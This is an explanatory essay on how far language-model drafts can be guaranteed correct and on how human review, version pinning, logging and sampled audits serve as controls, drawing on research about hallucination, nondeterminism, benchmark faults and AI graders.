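# Guarantees of correctness for language model outputs, and human review as a control

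## What a guarantee about a draft would have to say

Many organisations, including law firms and consultancies, now use language models, computer programs that generate text, to write first versions of their documents. A person usually reads the result before it goes out. Whoever approves this process needs to know what anyone can guarantee about the text and how much the human review adds. Here, a *draft* is text from a language model that no person has yet approved for use. A *defect* is anything in a draft that would make its owner send the draft back if they knew about it, such as a wrong figure, an invented source or an unsound judgement.

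Suppose, for illustration, that an office issues 10,000 AI-drafted briefs a year, and that 5% of the drafts contain at least one defect before review. Each brief sets out the facts of a case, adds up some amounts, grades how serious the matter is and recommends what to do. The share of drafts with a defect is the *defect rate*, or q, and here it gives 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 defective drafts a year. A draft with four wrong amounts counts only once. Nobody in the office knows which 500 drafts are defective.

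### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step until the text ends. The probability of a whole draft is therefore a product of many small steps:

P(t₁ … tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

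Developers set these probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the model to a very large body of text so that it assigns high probability to likely continuations of human writing. In post-training, they adjust the model, often by rewarding the kind of answer human raters prefer.

Generating a sentence doesn't involve checking whether it is true, so a false sentence can be a likely output. Some products let the model search documents first, which improves the text it continues from but doesn't add a check to the generating step. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Plausible but false statements like these are usually called *hallucinations*. Kalai and colleagues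 prove that pretraining would lead to some errors even if the training text contained none.

They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title, a university and a year, but none got the title or the year right, and nothing in the wording suggested an error. One reason for such confident errors is that, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains, raters in post-training often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so a fluent fabrication can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. Another is that most tests developers use to score models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

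A draft's confident tone is therefore a product of training, not good evidence that the draft is correct. Stated confidence would help if it had good *calibration*, meaning that statements made with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overestimating how often they are right. A strong passage also doesn't guarantee that the next one will be good. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because the same systems that answer expert-level mathematics questions struggle to count the objects in a picture.

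### Facts, rules and judgements

The office's briefs contain three kinds of output, and they differ in how anyone could show them to be wrong.

A person can look up some statements in a draft, such as the date of a filing or the existence of a cited case. Others can be checked with a rule and no outside source, such as whether the amounts add up to the stated total or whether every required heading is present. A model can get even very simple results of this second kind wrong. A one-line program that counts the Ds in DEEPSEEK always returns the correct answer, 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials run by Kalai and colleagues, and two other models gave answers as high as 6 and 7.

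The severity grade and the recommendation are *model judgements*: outputs that weigh considerations, and that nobody can settle by looking up one fact.

The difference matters because a guarantee needs a *specification*, a statement of what counts as correct that is exact enough to check an output against. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), it also needs a world model, which describes the circumstances in which the system operates, and a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification given that description. In the office, "every amount in the brief equals the amount in the case file" is a usable specification, and a short program can serve as the verifier. The world model is modest but easy to overlook, and it includes the assumption that the case file is right.

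Even a good specification can leave something out. In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues wrote in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* that a service fails either because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. For example, a brief can match the case file in every amount and still omit the fact that decides the case. Its owner would send it back, so it is defective even if it passes every check.

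The severity grade may have no agreed specification at all. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals compared unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupations, such as reports and spreadsheets. They took over an hour on average for each comparison and agreed with one another 71% of the time. If every comparison had only two possible verdicts, graders choosing at random would agree half the time. The 71% figure measures agreement on preferences, which take in style and layout as well as correctness, so the same experts might agree far more often that a given total is wrong.

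*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) calls tasks indeterminate when more than one rating may be correct, either because the criteria are ambiguous or because the raters disagree on principle. Clearer criteria can remove ambiguity but not disagreement on principle. The common practice of merging several raters' opinions into one *ground truth*, the answer that scorers treat as correct, hides this disagreement without settling it.

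Writing the criteria down in advance is also hard. The participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they had to grade outputs before they could say what their criteria were, and the criteria changed as they went. The paper calls this criteria drift. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes, but notes that people may be discovering what they really want or may only be reacting to the peculiarities of the examples they see. The same uncertainty applies to an office that writes its standard for severity grades after reading fifty drafts.

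Model judgements can also vary from run to run. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models rated the same answer ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the most frequent score. If only one grade is right, some of those ratings were wrong, but ten identical ratings could also have been wrong.

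Without the missing specification, the office can choose a substitute that is exact enough to check, such as "the grade equals the one that two senior members of staff agree on". But a guarantee based on this substitute covers only agreement with those two people. If both are too lenient, every brief can satisfy the guarantee and still have an unsound grade.

### Four kinds of promise

A *guarantee* is a statement about outputs that holds under stated assumptions, either in every case or with a stated probability. Vendors and managers use the word more loosely, for at least four different promises.

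The strongest guarantee is that something is **true for every input**. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can provide this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes it as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions, and adds that the models and methods available at the time did not allow strong assurances of this kind about the behaviour of the most capable AI systems. The software around a model is easier to verify. Suppose the office installs a program that blocks any brief citing a case number absent from the court register. An engineer can prove that no brief with an unlisted number gets past the program, whatever the model writes. The proof covers only the number, so a brief that gets through may still cite a real case that has nothing to do with the argument.

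A promise may instead be **true with a stated probability, under assumptions**. An example is "the range given for the cost of a claim will contain the final cost with at least 95% probability, provided that new claims come from the same population as the claims we used to set the ranges." The condition after "provided" is part of the promise. If the law changes in March and a new type of claim arrives, the 95% figure is no longer justified, and a reader can't tell this from any single brief.

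A **measured rate on past cases** is a more modest claim, such as "we examined 400 of last year's drafts and found defects in 20 of them." That 5% rate describes only those drafts. In GDPval, a published measurement by Patwardhan and colleagues, graders judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables to be as good as a human expert's or better. Such a rate is evidence about next year's work only if that work resembles the sample. The GDPval prompts included the full context for each task, which real assignments often lack, and performance fell when the researchers supplied less of it.

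Finally, a vendor might make a **contractual promise to pay for errors**, such as refunding the fee and paying a fixed sum for every brief in which the client finds an invented source. This promise can be valuable, and it gives the vendor a reason to be careful, but it doesn't specify how often invented sources will occur. A vendor with a high error rate could still offer it by charging a high price. The promise also doesn't change professional duties. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, courts have sanctioned lawyers for briefs containing hallucinations, and the lawyer, not the tool, is responsible for the accuracy of a filing. The contract must also define the errors it covers clearly enough for the parties to tell when payment is due. "Invented source" is clear enough, but "unsound recommendation" is so open to dispute that it could easily lead to a lawsuit.

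Only the first two promises are strictly guarantees. A measured rate can become one once somebody states and defends the assumption that the rate found in past cases will hold for future ones.

### The model's error and the system's error

It also matters what the guarantee covers. The *system* is everything that produces the released document: the model, the instructions, the sources, the software checks and the reviewers. Avižienis and colleagues also allow a system to include people, and they point out that many errors inside a system never reach the outside and so never cause a failure. They treat repair as a form of fault tolerance when the system includes the person who does the repair.

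A wrong total in a draft is the model's error. If a reviewer corrects it, the system has worked. If the brief goes out with the wrong total, it contains a *released defect*, which is the system's error. The system can also err when the model has not, as when the model accurately copies an amount from an outdated file, or when a reviewer changes a correct figure to a wrong one.

A claim that 95% of drafts are free of defects describes the drafts before the office reviews them. The people who receive the briefs care about defects in the released versions, and the number of those also depends on the *catch rate*, s, the share of defective drafts whose defect the review finds and corrects. A vendor can test the model, but only the office can test the whole system, because that includes its own files, instructions and reviewers.

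### Human review as a compensating control

In auditing and security, a *control* is a "measure that is modifying risk", according to one of the definitions collected in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *security control and privacy control*. An organisation adds a *compensating control* when it cannot have, or cannot rely on, the safeguard it would prefer. The compensating control is meant to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. NIST's current definition, in its entry *compensating controls*, is stricter and requires "equivalent or comparable protection".

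The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the rules for organisations that handle card payments, sets the most detailed conditions for a substitute. An organisation may use one only if a legitimate, documented constraint prevents it from meeting the original requirement. The substitute must match that requirement in intent and rigour, offer a similar level of defence, go beyond what other rules already demand, and deal with any extra risk that the departure creates. It must work now and in the future, and it cannot make up for a task missed in the past. The Council gives the example of administrators' passwords that travel over a network unencrypted. Rules that make the passwords longer or lock out intruders do not compensate, because the danger is that someone intercepts the password, which neither rule prevents.

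None of these rules binds an office that writes briefs, but they make it easier to say what human review is for. The office would prefer a verifier that establishes, before release, that each draft is free of defects. No such verifier exists for model judgements, and often there is no specification for it to use, so human review has to compensate.

Totals and case numbers are different, because a program could check them. If reviewers add up columns by hand, it is because nobody has built that program. *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* reserves compensating controls for organisations that cannot meet a requirement as stated, as opposed to those that choose to meet it in another way. By that test, checking a total by hand is not a compensating control. Existing requirements do not count as compensating controls either, so if a manager already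 had to sign every brief when people wrote them, the same signature does not offset the risk the model introduced.

Review must also be precise enough to catch the defects in question. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing internal controls at US public companies, credits a compensating control only if it operates precisely enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material, meaning large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. A reviewer who reads a brief for tone and argument will probably miss two transposed digits. The standard also treats a control as deficient if the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do it well, and it describes controls that depend on human diligence as subject to lapses. One such lapse in reviewing machine output is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine produces and discount evidence against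 it.

Review happens before a brief is released, and an audit happens after. PCAOB distinguishes preventive controls, which stop errors from occurring, from detective controls, which find errors that have already occurred. Review is a little of both, because detecting a defect in the draft prevents one in the released brief, while an audit can only detect. According to the commentary on Mondaq, review of each output before use is the only form of oversight that directly addresses the accuracy of a claim before it does damage, but it is also the slowest and most expensive. If the office audits 200 of its 10,000 released briefs, the other 9,800 remain unread, and any defect the audit finds has already reached its reader. The audit can still show which kinds of defect get through and roughly how often, which the office needs to know before it changes the instructions or the review.

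## Fixing the model, the instructions and the settings

The office's 5% defect rate applies to one particular combination of model, instructions and files. If any of these changes, the rate and the kinds of defect reviewers need to look for may change too. The office should therefore fix what it can before it measures anything. It can stay with one version of the model, freeze the instructions and settings, keep copies of the source documents, and log all of this for every draft. These steps make drafts more repeatable, though not perfectly so, and a repeatable draft can still be wrong.

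### Choosing and pinning a model version

A vendor may replace the model behind a product name without changing the name. To *pin* a version is to request the same exact version every time, so that a new release doesn't replace it unnoticed. For example, *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) used a version of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini whose name ends in a date, 20250501. If the office's system uses a second model, perhaps to extract amounts from scanned letters, that model needs to be pinned too.

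Pinning removes the differences between one version and the next, but the chosen version keeps its own errors. With a hosted model, the vendor still decides which hardware and software handle each request, and Nicholson could neither see nor control those details. An office has more control over an *open-weight* model, whose parameters (the numbers set in training) anyone can download, because it can keep both the model file and the software that runs it. Vendors eventually withdraw old versions, so a pin on a hosted model is temporary, but it gives the office time to test the successor.

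### Freezing the instructions

The instructions are the text sent to the model with every case file, and they specify the required headings, the severity scale and the form of the recommendation. Freezing them means everyone uses the same approved wording, and any change requires a new version number and a new test. This removes the variation in output that arises when staff phrase the same request differently. The amount of variation depends on how sensitive the model is to wording, and the evidence on this looks contradictory at first.

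Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models questions from the Law School Admission Test, the multiple-choice exam for American law schools. The models answered each question under three sets of instructions. One asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and use a prescribed method of elimination, and the third told it to reply with only a single letter. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored between 96.5% and roughly 99% under all three sets. A smaller model, QwQ-32B, stayed at about 93%. On a separate 77-question test, Kimi K2 Thinking answered every question correctly when simply asked for the answer and missed three when told to give only a letter, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

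Two clinical studies suggest otherwise. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) took 200 multiple-choice medical questions and had a model reword each one in ten ways, such as by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Software and a clinician then removed the rewordings that changed the meaning, leaving 1,761 of the 2,000. The filtering was needed because programs that compare sentences give "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" very similar scores. The researchers tested 16 open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and always took the most probable answer so that answers did not vary by chance. Further training on medical text did not reliably make a model's answers stable. Shifts in a model's confidence were only weakly related to changes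 in its answers, so they would be a poor warning sign.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They mostly tolerated synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed or the text contained a misleading cue. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original description of a 72-year-old smoker with a cough and wheezing. It kept the diagnosis when the vocabulary changed, but ignored the required output format. When the sentence structure changed, it chose pulmonary oedema.

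These results conflict less than they seem to. Ku changed the instructions around a question but not the question itself, whereas the clinical studies changed the description of the case. Ku's leading models were also much stronger than those in the clinical studies, and they worked through each problem before answering. Either difference could explain the different results. None of the three studies tested anything like a whole brief, and Ku warns that performance on written legal reasoning may differ substantially from multiple-choice performance.

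Freezing the instructions is therefore worthwhile for the office, but it covers only half of the text the model reads. The office can't freeze the other half, because claimants and police officers will go on describing similar events in different words.

Two sets of instructions that score equally well may still fail on different cases. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on four models from two families, found that an average of 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A phrasing that helped with one example could hurt with another, and no single phrasing was likely to be best or worst for all of them. Two versions of the office's instructions might therefore each produce five defective drafts in a test of 100 cases, but on different cases, and anyone who compared only the totals would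 miss the difference.

### Fixing the sampling settings

The *temperature* setting controls how randomly the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, while at 0.7 it sometimes picks less likely ones.

Nicholson ran the same prompts twenty or thirty times each on two small models. At a temperature of 0.7, both models produced a new text on almost every run. At zero, the number of distinct texts was still 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. In thirty runs, 24% is about seven distinct texts, while a perfectly repeatable model would produce one, or 3%. When Nicholson also varied the wording of the prompts slightly, the figures at temperature zero rose to 57% and 27%. These figures count any difference in wording, including harmless paraphrase, so they don't measure how often the substance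 changed.

Other settings can matter more than temperature. Some models let users turn off reasoning, the working-out they do before they answer. When Ku turned it off for GPT-5, accuracy on the 1,037 questions fell from 98.8% to 95.5%, or from about 12 wrong answers to 47. Turning off reasoning to save money could therefore cause far more errors than rewording the instructions. The office should also fix the maximum output length, because a low limit can cut off the end of a brief.

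### Why temperature zero does not ensure identical drafts

If the software always takes the most likely token, any remaining variation must come from differences in the probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to the way computers add numbers.

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in *floating-point* form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, for example, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because there is no room for the rest of 1253.4. Since every addition may involve rounding, the order of the additions can change the result:

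(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first sum, rounding removes 0.1 because it is so small compared with the huge number. In the second, the huge numbers cancel out first, so 0.1 remains.

To compute its probabilities, a model adds up very long lists of numbers. The processor divides these sums among many cores, and the best way to divide them depends on how many requests it is handling together, called the *batch* size. Batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server, so the same request can produce slightly different probabilities at 9 a.m. and at noon. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice.

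Many engineers had blamed the variation on cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for language models, because the calculations that produce the text give identical results when the whole batch is identical. The variation a customer sees comes from changes in the rest of the batch.

To measure the effect, the lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses continued the sentence about Feynman's birthplace with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so that first difference did no harm, but in one of the office's briefs the near-tie might be between "moderate" and "serious".

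*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examined token probabilities in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters while other requests ran alongside. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted significantly from run to run, but those close to 0 or 1 moved much less. A case number that the model copies from the file is therefore probably more stable than a severity grade for which several options have substantial probability. Long drafts are also more exposed than short ones because they contain more points where the text can diverge.

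The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called *batch invariance*. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation in which the model sums long lists, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The model runs more slowly this way, because the processor can no longer choose the quickest way to divide up each sum. Generating 1,000 short texts with the smaller Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

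LMSYS's follow-up, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, describes a faster version for SGLang, a program that runs language models. Its average slowdown was about 34%, compared with 62% for Thinking Machines Lab's improved version. In 50 trials of one prompt, ordinary operation produced as many as 18 different texts, while the batch-invariant mode always produced one. The new version also accepts a *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices, so drafts can be repeatable even above temperature zero. At the time, it worked only for models that use all their parameters for every token, which excluded many of the largest. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

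Only the server's operator can install batch-invariant software, and changing the hardware or software version can still change the results. Server load may not be the only cause of variation. Nicholson ran llama3.1-8b locally, one request at a time with a fixed seed, and still got more than one output for some prompts.

Most offices can do without the extra repeatability of batch invariance, because they release one draft of each brief and can store it instead of generating it again. Batch invariance is more useful to an engineer investigating why a draft went wrong, who can then change one thing at a time and know that any difference in the text came from that change.

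### Freezing the source documents

Two drafts of the same brief may also differ because the model received different text. If it searches a live folder, a letter that arrives between two runs can change the facts, and an update to the search software can change which passages reach the model. The office can prevent this by copying the case file when drafting begins, giving the model only that copy, and recording which passages the search returned. A reviewer who doubts an amount can then open the page as the model received it.

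The frozen copy may still contain errors, and it can also go out of date, since a payment that arrives on Tuesday is missing from Monday's copy. The office should therefore make a fresh copy for each brief and check, just before release, whether the live file has changed. Shared material such as statutes and fee tables needs an expiry date, or the system will keep quoting last year's fees.

### A repeatable system repeats its mistakes

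Suppose the office has done all of this and runs its own batch-invariant server. Its case files list returned deposits in the same column as payments, and the model wrongly adds the deposits to the amount owed. Of the year's 10,000 cases, 300 involve a returned deposit, and the model makes this mistake in all of them, which accounts for 300 of the 500 defective drafts. If a manager reruns one of these cases ten times, the model produces the same wrong total each time.

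A system is *consistent* if its outputs agree with each other, and *correct* if they meet the specification. Rerunning the system can't establish correctness, because reruns add no information about the right answer. But consistency makes a mistake easier to repair. Once a reviewer has noticed the mistake with one deposit, the office can search its records for the other 299 cases, correct the instructions, and test the correction on all of them.

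Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gives a real example from biology. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 received statistics on 127 genes whose activity might differ between two kinds of tissue sample, and had to pick the 20 most likely to show a real difference. Each model did this ten times at temperature zero and returned the same selection every time. Riasat compared these selections with a reference ranking from standard statistical software. Gemini's matched it completely, GPT-5.2's shared 5 of the 20 genes with it, and Claude's shared none.

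The result for GPT-5.2 doesn't prove that it was wrong, because the reference ranked the genes by statistical significance alone, while the instructions were to consider effect size as well. Claude made a clearer error in a related ranking task, where it returned 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table. This error was as repeatable as any correct answer, but a simple program that looked up each name would have caught it.

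Riasat also varied the instructions. One version told the models to use both effect size and significance, and the other told them to rank mainly by effect size. GPT-5.2 kept 17 of its 20 genes, Gemini kept 3, and Claude kept all 20. Riasat presents this as sensitivity to a small change in wording, but the second version sets a different criterion, so Gemini may have been right to change its selection and Claude wrong not to. The study also used only one dataset. Even so, a user could not have told from ten identical runs that one sentence in the instructions had determined most of Gemini's selection. An office that changes "grade by the harm done" to "grade mainly by the sum at stake" could change many of its grades in the same way, and the new grades would look just as stable as the old ones.

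Some mistakes are less persistent. Ku also collected five answers to each LSAT question and took the most common one. Ku writes that the models typically gave the same wrong answer all five times, but across the 1,037 questions the vote corrected 18 of GPT-5's roughly 28 initial errors and 9 of DeepSeek-R1's roughly 30. Voting can thus remove mistakes that a model makes only occasionally. Mistakes that the model makes most of the time remain, and agreement among the answers can make them look more trustworthy.

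### Logging every draft and noticing changes

A log helps the office find out where a variation came from, though it doesn't remove any variation. For each draft, the log should record the model version requested, the version that the vendor's system reports, the version number of the instructions, all settings, the source passages, the full text, the results of any software checks and the reviewer's corrections. The log will contain everything confidential in the case files, so it needs the same protection.

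The office's record should reveal unannounced model updates, among other events. If the office has not pinned the version, the vendor can replace the model without notice. Even if the version is pinned, the vendor can change the software that runs the model. In both cases, the office's own entries for instructions and settings stay the same. The reported version may change, but if it doesn't, the office has to look for evidence in the outputs. Fu and colleagues mention earlier work that compared outputs to detect whether a provider had substituted a cheaper version of a model.

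The office can do something similar by rerunning 50 old case files every week and comparing the totals, grades and recommendations, since the wording varies anyway. If two of the 50 grades usually differ from the week before, but 14 differ one week, something has probably changed. On a batch-invariant server at temperature zero, even one different word would be suspicious. The log of ordinary drafts may also show the change, through a sudden shift in length or a rise in reviewers' corrections.

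The old defect rate does not apply to drafts written after an update. The office produces about 200 briefs a week, so an update that goes unnoticed for a week affects about 200 drafts, which the office can identify from the log.

A new kind of input is harder to spot. Suppose the first claims under a new law arrive in March. The model, instructions and settings have not changed, and the 50 old files give their usual results because none of them involves the new law. The change appears only in the log entries that describe the inputs and in the results for those cases. In one week, the software checks might reject 6 of 30 drafts on the new claims and 2 of the other 170. The overall rejection rate would be 4%, which could look like normal variation, but the rate for the new claims would be 20%. The office can see this only if the log records the type of each case.

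Even that works only when software can detect the defects. To find out whether the model grades the new claims too leniently, someone has to read a sample of those drafts and check the grades.

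## Measuring how often the system is wrong

The office's 5% defect rate is only an assumption. A real office would have to measure its own rate by having people read a sample of drafts closely enough to find their defects.

### Auditing a random sample

Before anyone reads a draft, the office has to turn its general definition of a defect into detailed rules, or two auditors could report different rates for the same drafts. It might decide that a total off by a penny is a defect but a misspelt street name is not. Since people's criteria tend to shift as they read, the auditors can practise on 30 drafts, settle the borderline cases and leave those 30 out of the result.

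The office then numbers all the drafts in its log and has software pick 400 at random. If staff choose the drafts, they may favour short ones, and the first 400 drafts from January may differ from those written in July. The auditors should read the stored drafts as they stood before review rather than generate new ones, because the model might write something different the second time.

The audit should also be blind, as it is in Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves. The office's auditors shouldn't know the model version, the reviewer's corrections or one another's findings. The office can mix in some briefs that people wrote without AI, which keeps auditors from assuming that a machine wrote what they are reading and provides a human defect rate for comparison.

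Suppose the auditors find defects in 20 of the 400 drafts, or 5%. Another random 400 would probably give a slightly different figure, so the result needs a *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For n drafts and an observed rate p, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 20 drafts in a sample of 400 are defective, the 95% confidence interval for the defect rate is 3.3% to 7.6%, or 330 to 760 defective drafts a year out of 10,000. If 5 in a sample of 100 are defective, the interval is 2.2% to 11.2%.

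The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), has zero width when the auditors find no defects, which would imply that the model never errs even if they checked only ten drafts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore recommends Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for small samples. The tests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favour Wilson's interval for pass-or-fail data, though the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian alternative, did about as well.

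### What a run of clean audits can show

If the true defect rate is q, a randomly chosen draft is clean with probability 1 − q, and k drafts are all clean with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The office can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it cannot rule out is the solution of

(1 − q)ᵏ = 0.05, which is q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For large k this is close to 3/k, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

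| Clean audits | Highest rate not ruled out | Defective drafts in 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

If the office audits 300 drafts and finds no defects, it still cannot rule out 99 defective briefs a year. The true rate may be much lower, but the audit cannot show whether it is. If one of the 300 drafts is defective, the upper bound on the defect rate rises to about 1.6%.

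Lijo uses the bound to work out when a person could reasonably stop checking drafts. In Lijo's example, a missed defect takes ten hours to fix and a checker needs five minutes on average to find one, so checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. The office would need 352 clean audits on the same kind of task to show at 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

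Stronger claims quickly become impractical to test. Showing that the error rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 audits that find no errors. An office that writes 10,000 briefs a year would need thirty years to produce that many briefs, and it could not change the model during that time.

A year without a defective brief is also weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. If an office releases 10,000 briefs a year and the system's true defect rate is one in 10,000, the chance of a year without any defects is (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Even at this low rate, the office should expect at least one defective brief in most years. A system with three times the defect rate would still have a 5% chance of a year without any. These figures assume that somebody would notice every defect, so the evidence is weaker still if the office audits nothing and simply receives no complaints.

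### From single claims to whole briefs

The error rate per document can be much higher than the error rate per claim. Suppose each brief contains 20 factual claims, each claim is wrong with probability c, and the errors are independent. The probability that a brief contains no errors is then (1 − c)²⁰. For 95% of briefs to be free of errors, c must be 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or 0.26%. The office's model could therefore get 99.74% of its claims right and still produce 500 defective drafts a year. At 99% accuracy per claim, 18% of the drafts would be defective.

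Errors are often not independent. A model that misreads one returned deposit may also get the subtotal, the total and the interest wrong. In 10,000 draft briefs with 20 claims each, an error rate of 0.26% means about 512 wrong claims. These would affect about 500 drafts if the errors were independent, but only 128 if they came in groups of four. The office can't work out the share of defective drafts from the share of wrong claims, or the reverse, unless it knows how errors cluster, so auditors should record every wrong claim they find as well as whether the draft is defective.

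### Benchmarks with wrong answers

Repeated audits are expensive, so the office may want a fixed set of old cases with known answers, which a program can use to score every new model version. AI developers compare models using public test sets like this, called *benchmarks*. But some of a benchmark's answers can be wrong, which can cause it to mark correct work as wrong or incorrect work as right.

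SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and a model passes a problem if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six experienced engineers. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For instance, one test required a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

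OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty problems are more likely to end up in such a group, so the 59% rate cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. Even that would matter, because the best published scores had reached 80.9% and developers were competing over the last few points.

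OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, presumably because the projects were in the training data. An office that tests a model on old cases with published judgments runs the same risk, so it should test on cases that have never been public.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then examined that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731), and human engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that had passed the filter, so both counts omit any broken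 tasks among them.

A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, used a random sample of 100 problems instead. The problem it found most often was lenient tests that barely checked the required function. The human engineers in OpenAI's audit reported such tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than double the agents' figure. A search that starts from failed attempts will probably miss lenient tests, because they produce passes, which few people investigate. Lenient tests make a model look better than it is, unlike overly strict tests, which make it look worse. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an extreme case from an earlier audit, in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks.

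The office's answer key will have mistakes of both kinds. If 2% of the totals in the old briefs are wrong, a model that adds perfectly will appear to have a 2% error rate. When a draft disagrees with the key, somebody should check the case file to see which is right. They should also check a sample of drafts that agree with the key, because otherwise nobody will find the errors that the model and the key share.

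### AI graders and the wording of the question

A fixed answer key doesn't cover this year's new cases. The office could have a second model read all 10,000 drafts and flag the defective ones, which would cost far less than human audits. But the second model will also make errors, and its verdicts may depend on how the office words the question.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how the wording of an instruction affected the verdicts of 25 models, using 880 items that people had already labelled. Each model judged an item under two instructions intended to ask the same thing, such as whether a statement was factually correct and whether it was accurate. Because a model may change its verdict even when the wording stays the same, the researchers also repeated the same instruction and counted only the additional disagreement that rewording caused.

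When the models rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, rewording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points on average. The loss was 5.7 points when they judged whether a statement was true, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. The researchers treated losses under 2 points as unimportant. After they accounted for similarity between models from the same vendor, only the losses for coherence and truth were clearly above that threshold.

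Much of the coherence result came from the five-point scale. When the researchers merged the ratings into high and low, the loss fell from 18 points to about 7, and most disagreements on the full scale were by only one point. So the office will probably get steadier answers if it asks "Does the total match the case file?" than if it asks for a mark out of five. The study included no OpenAI models. No independent judge confirmed that the paired instructions ask the same question, so some of the measured effect could reflect differences in meaning.

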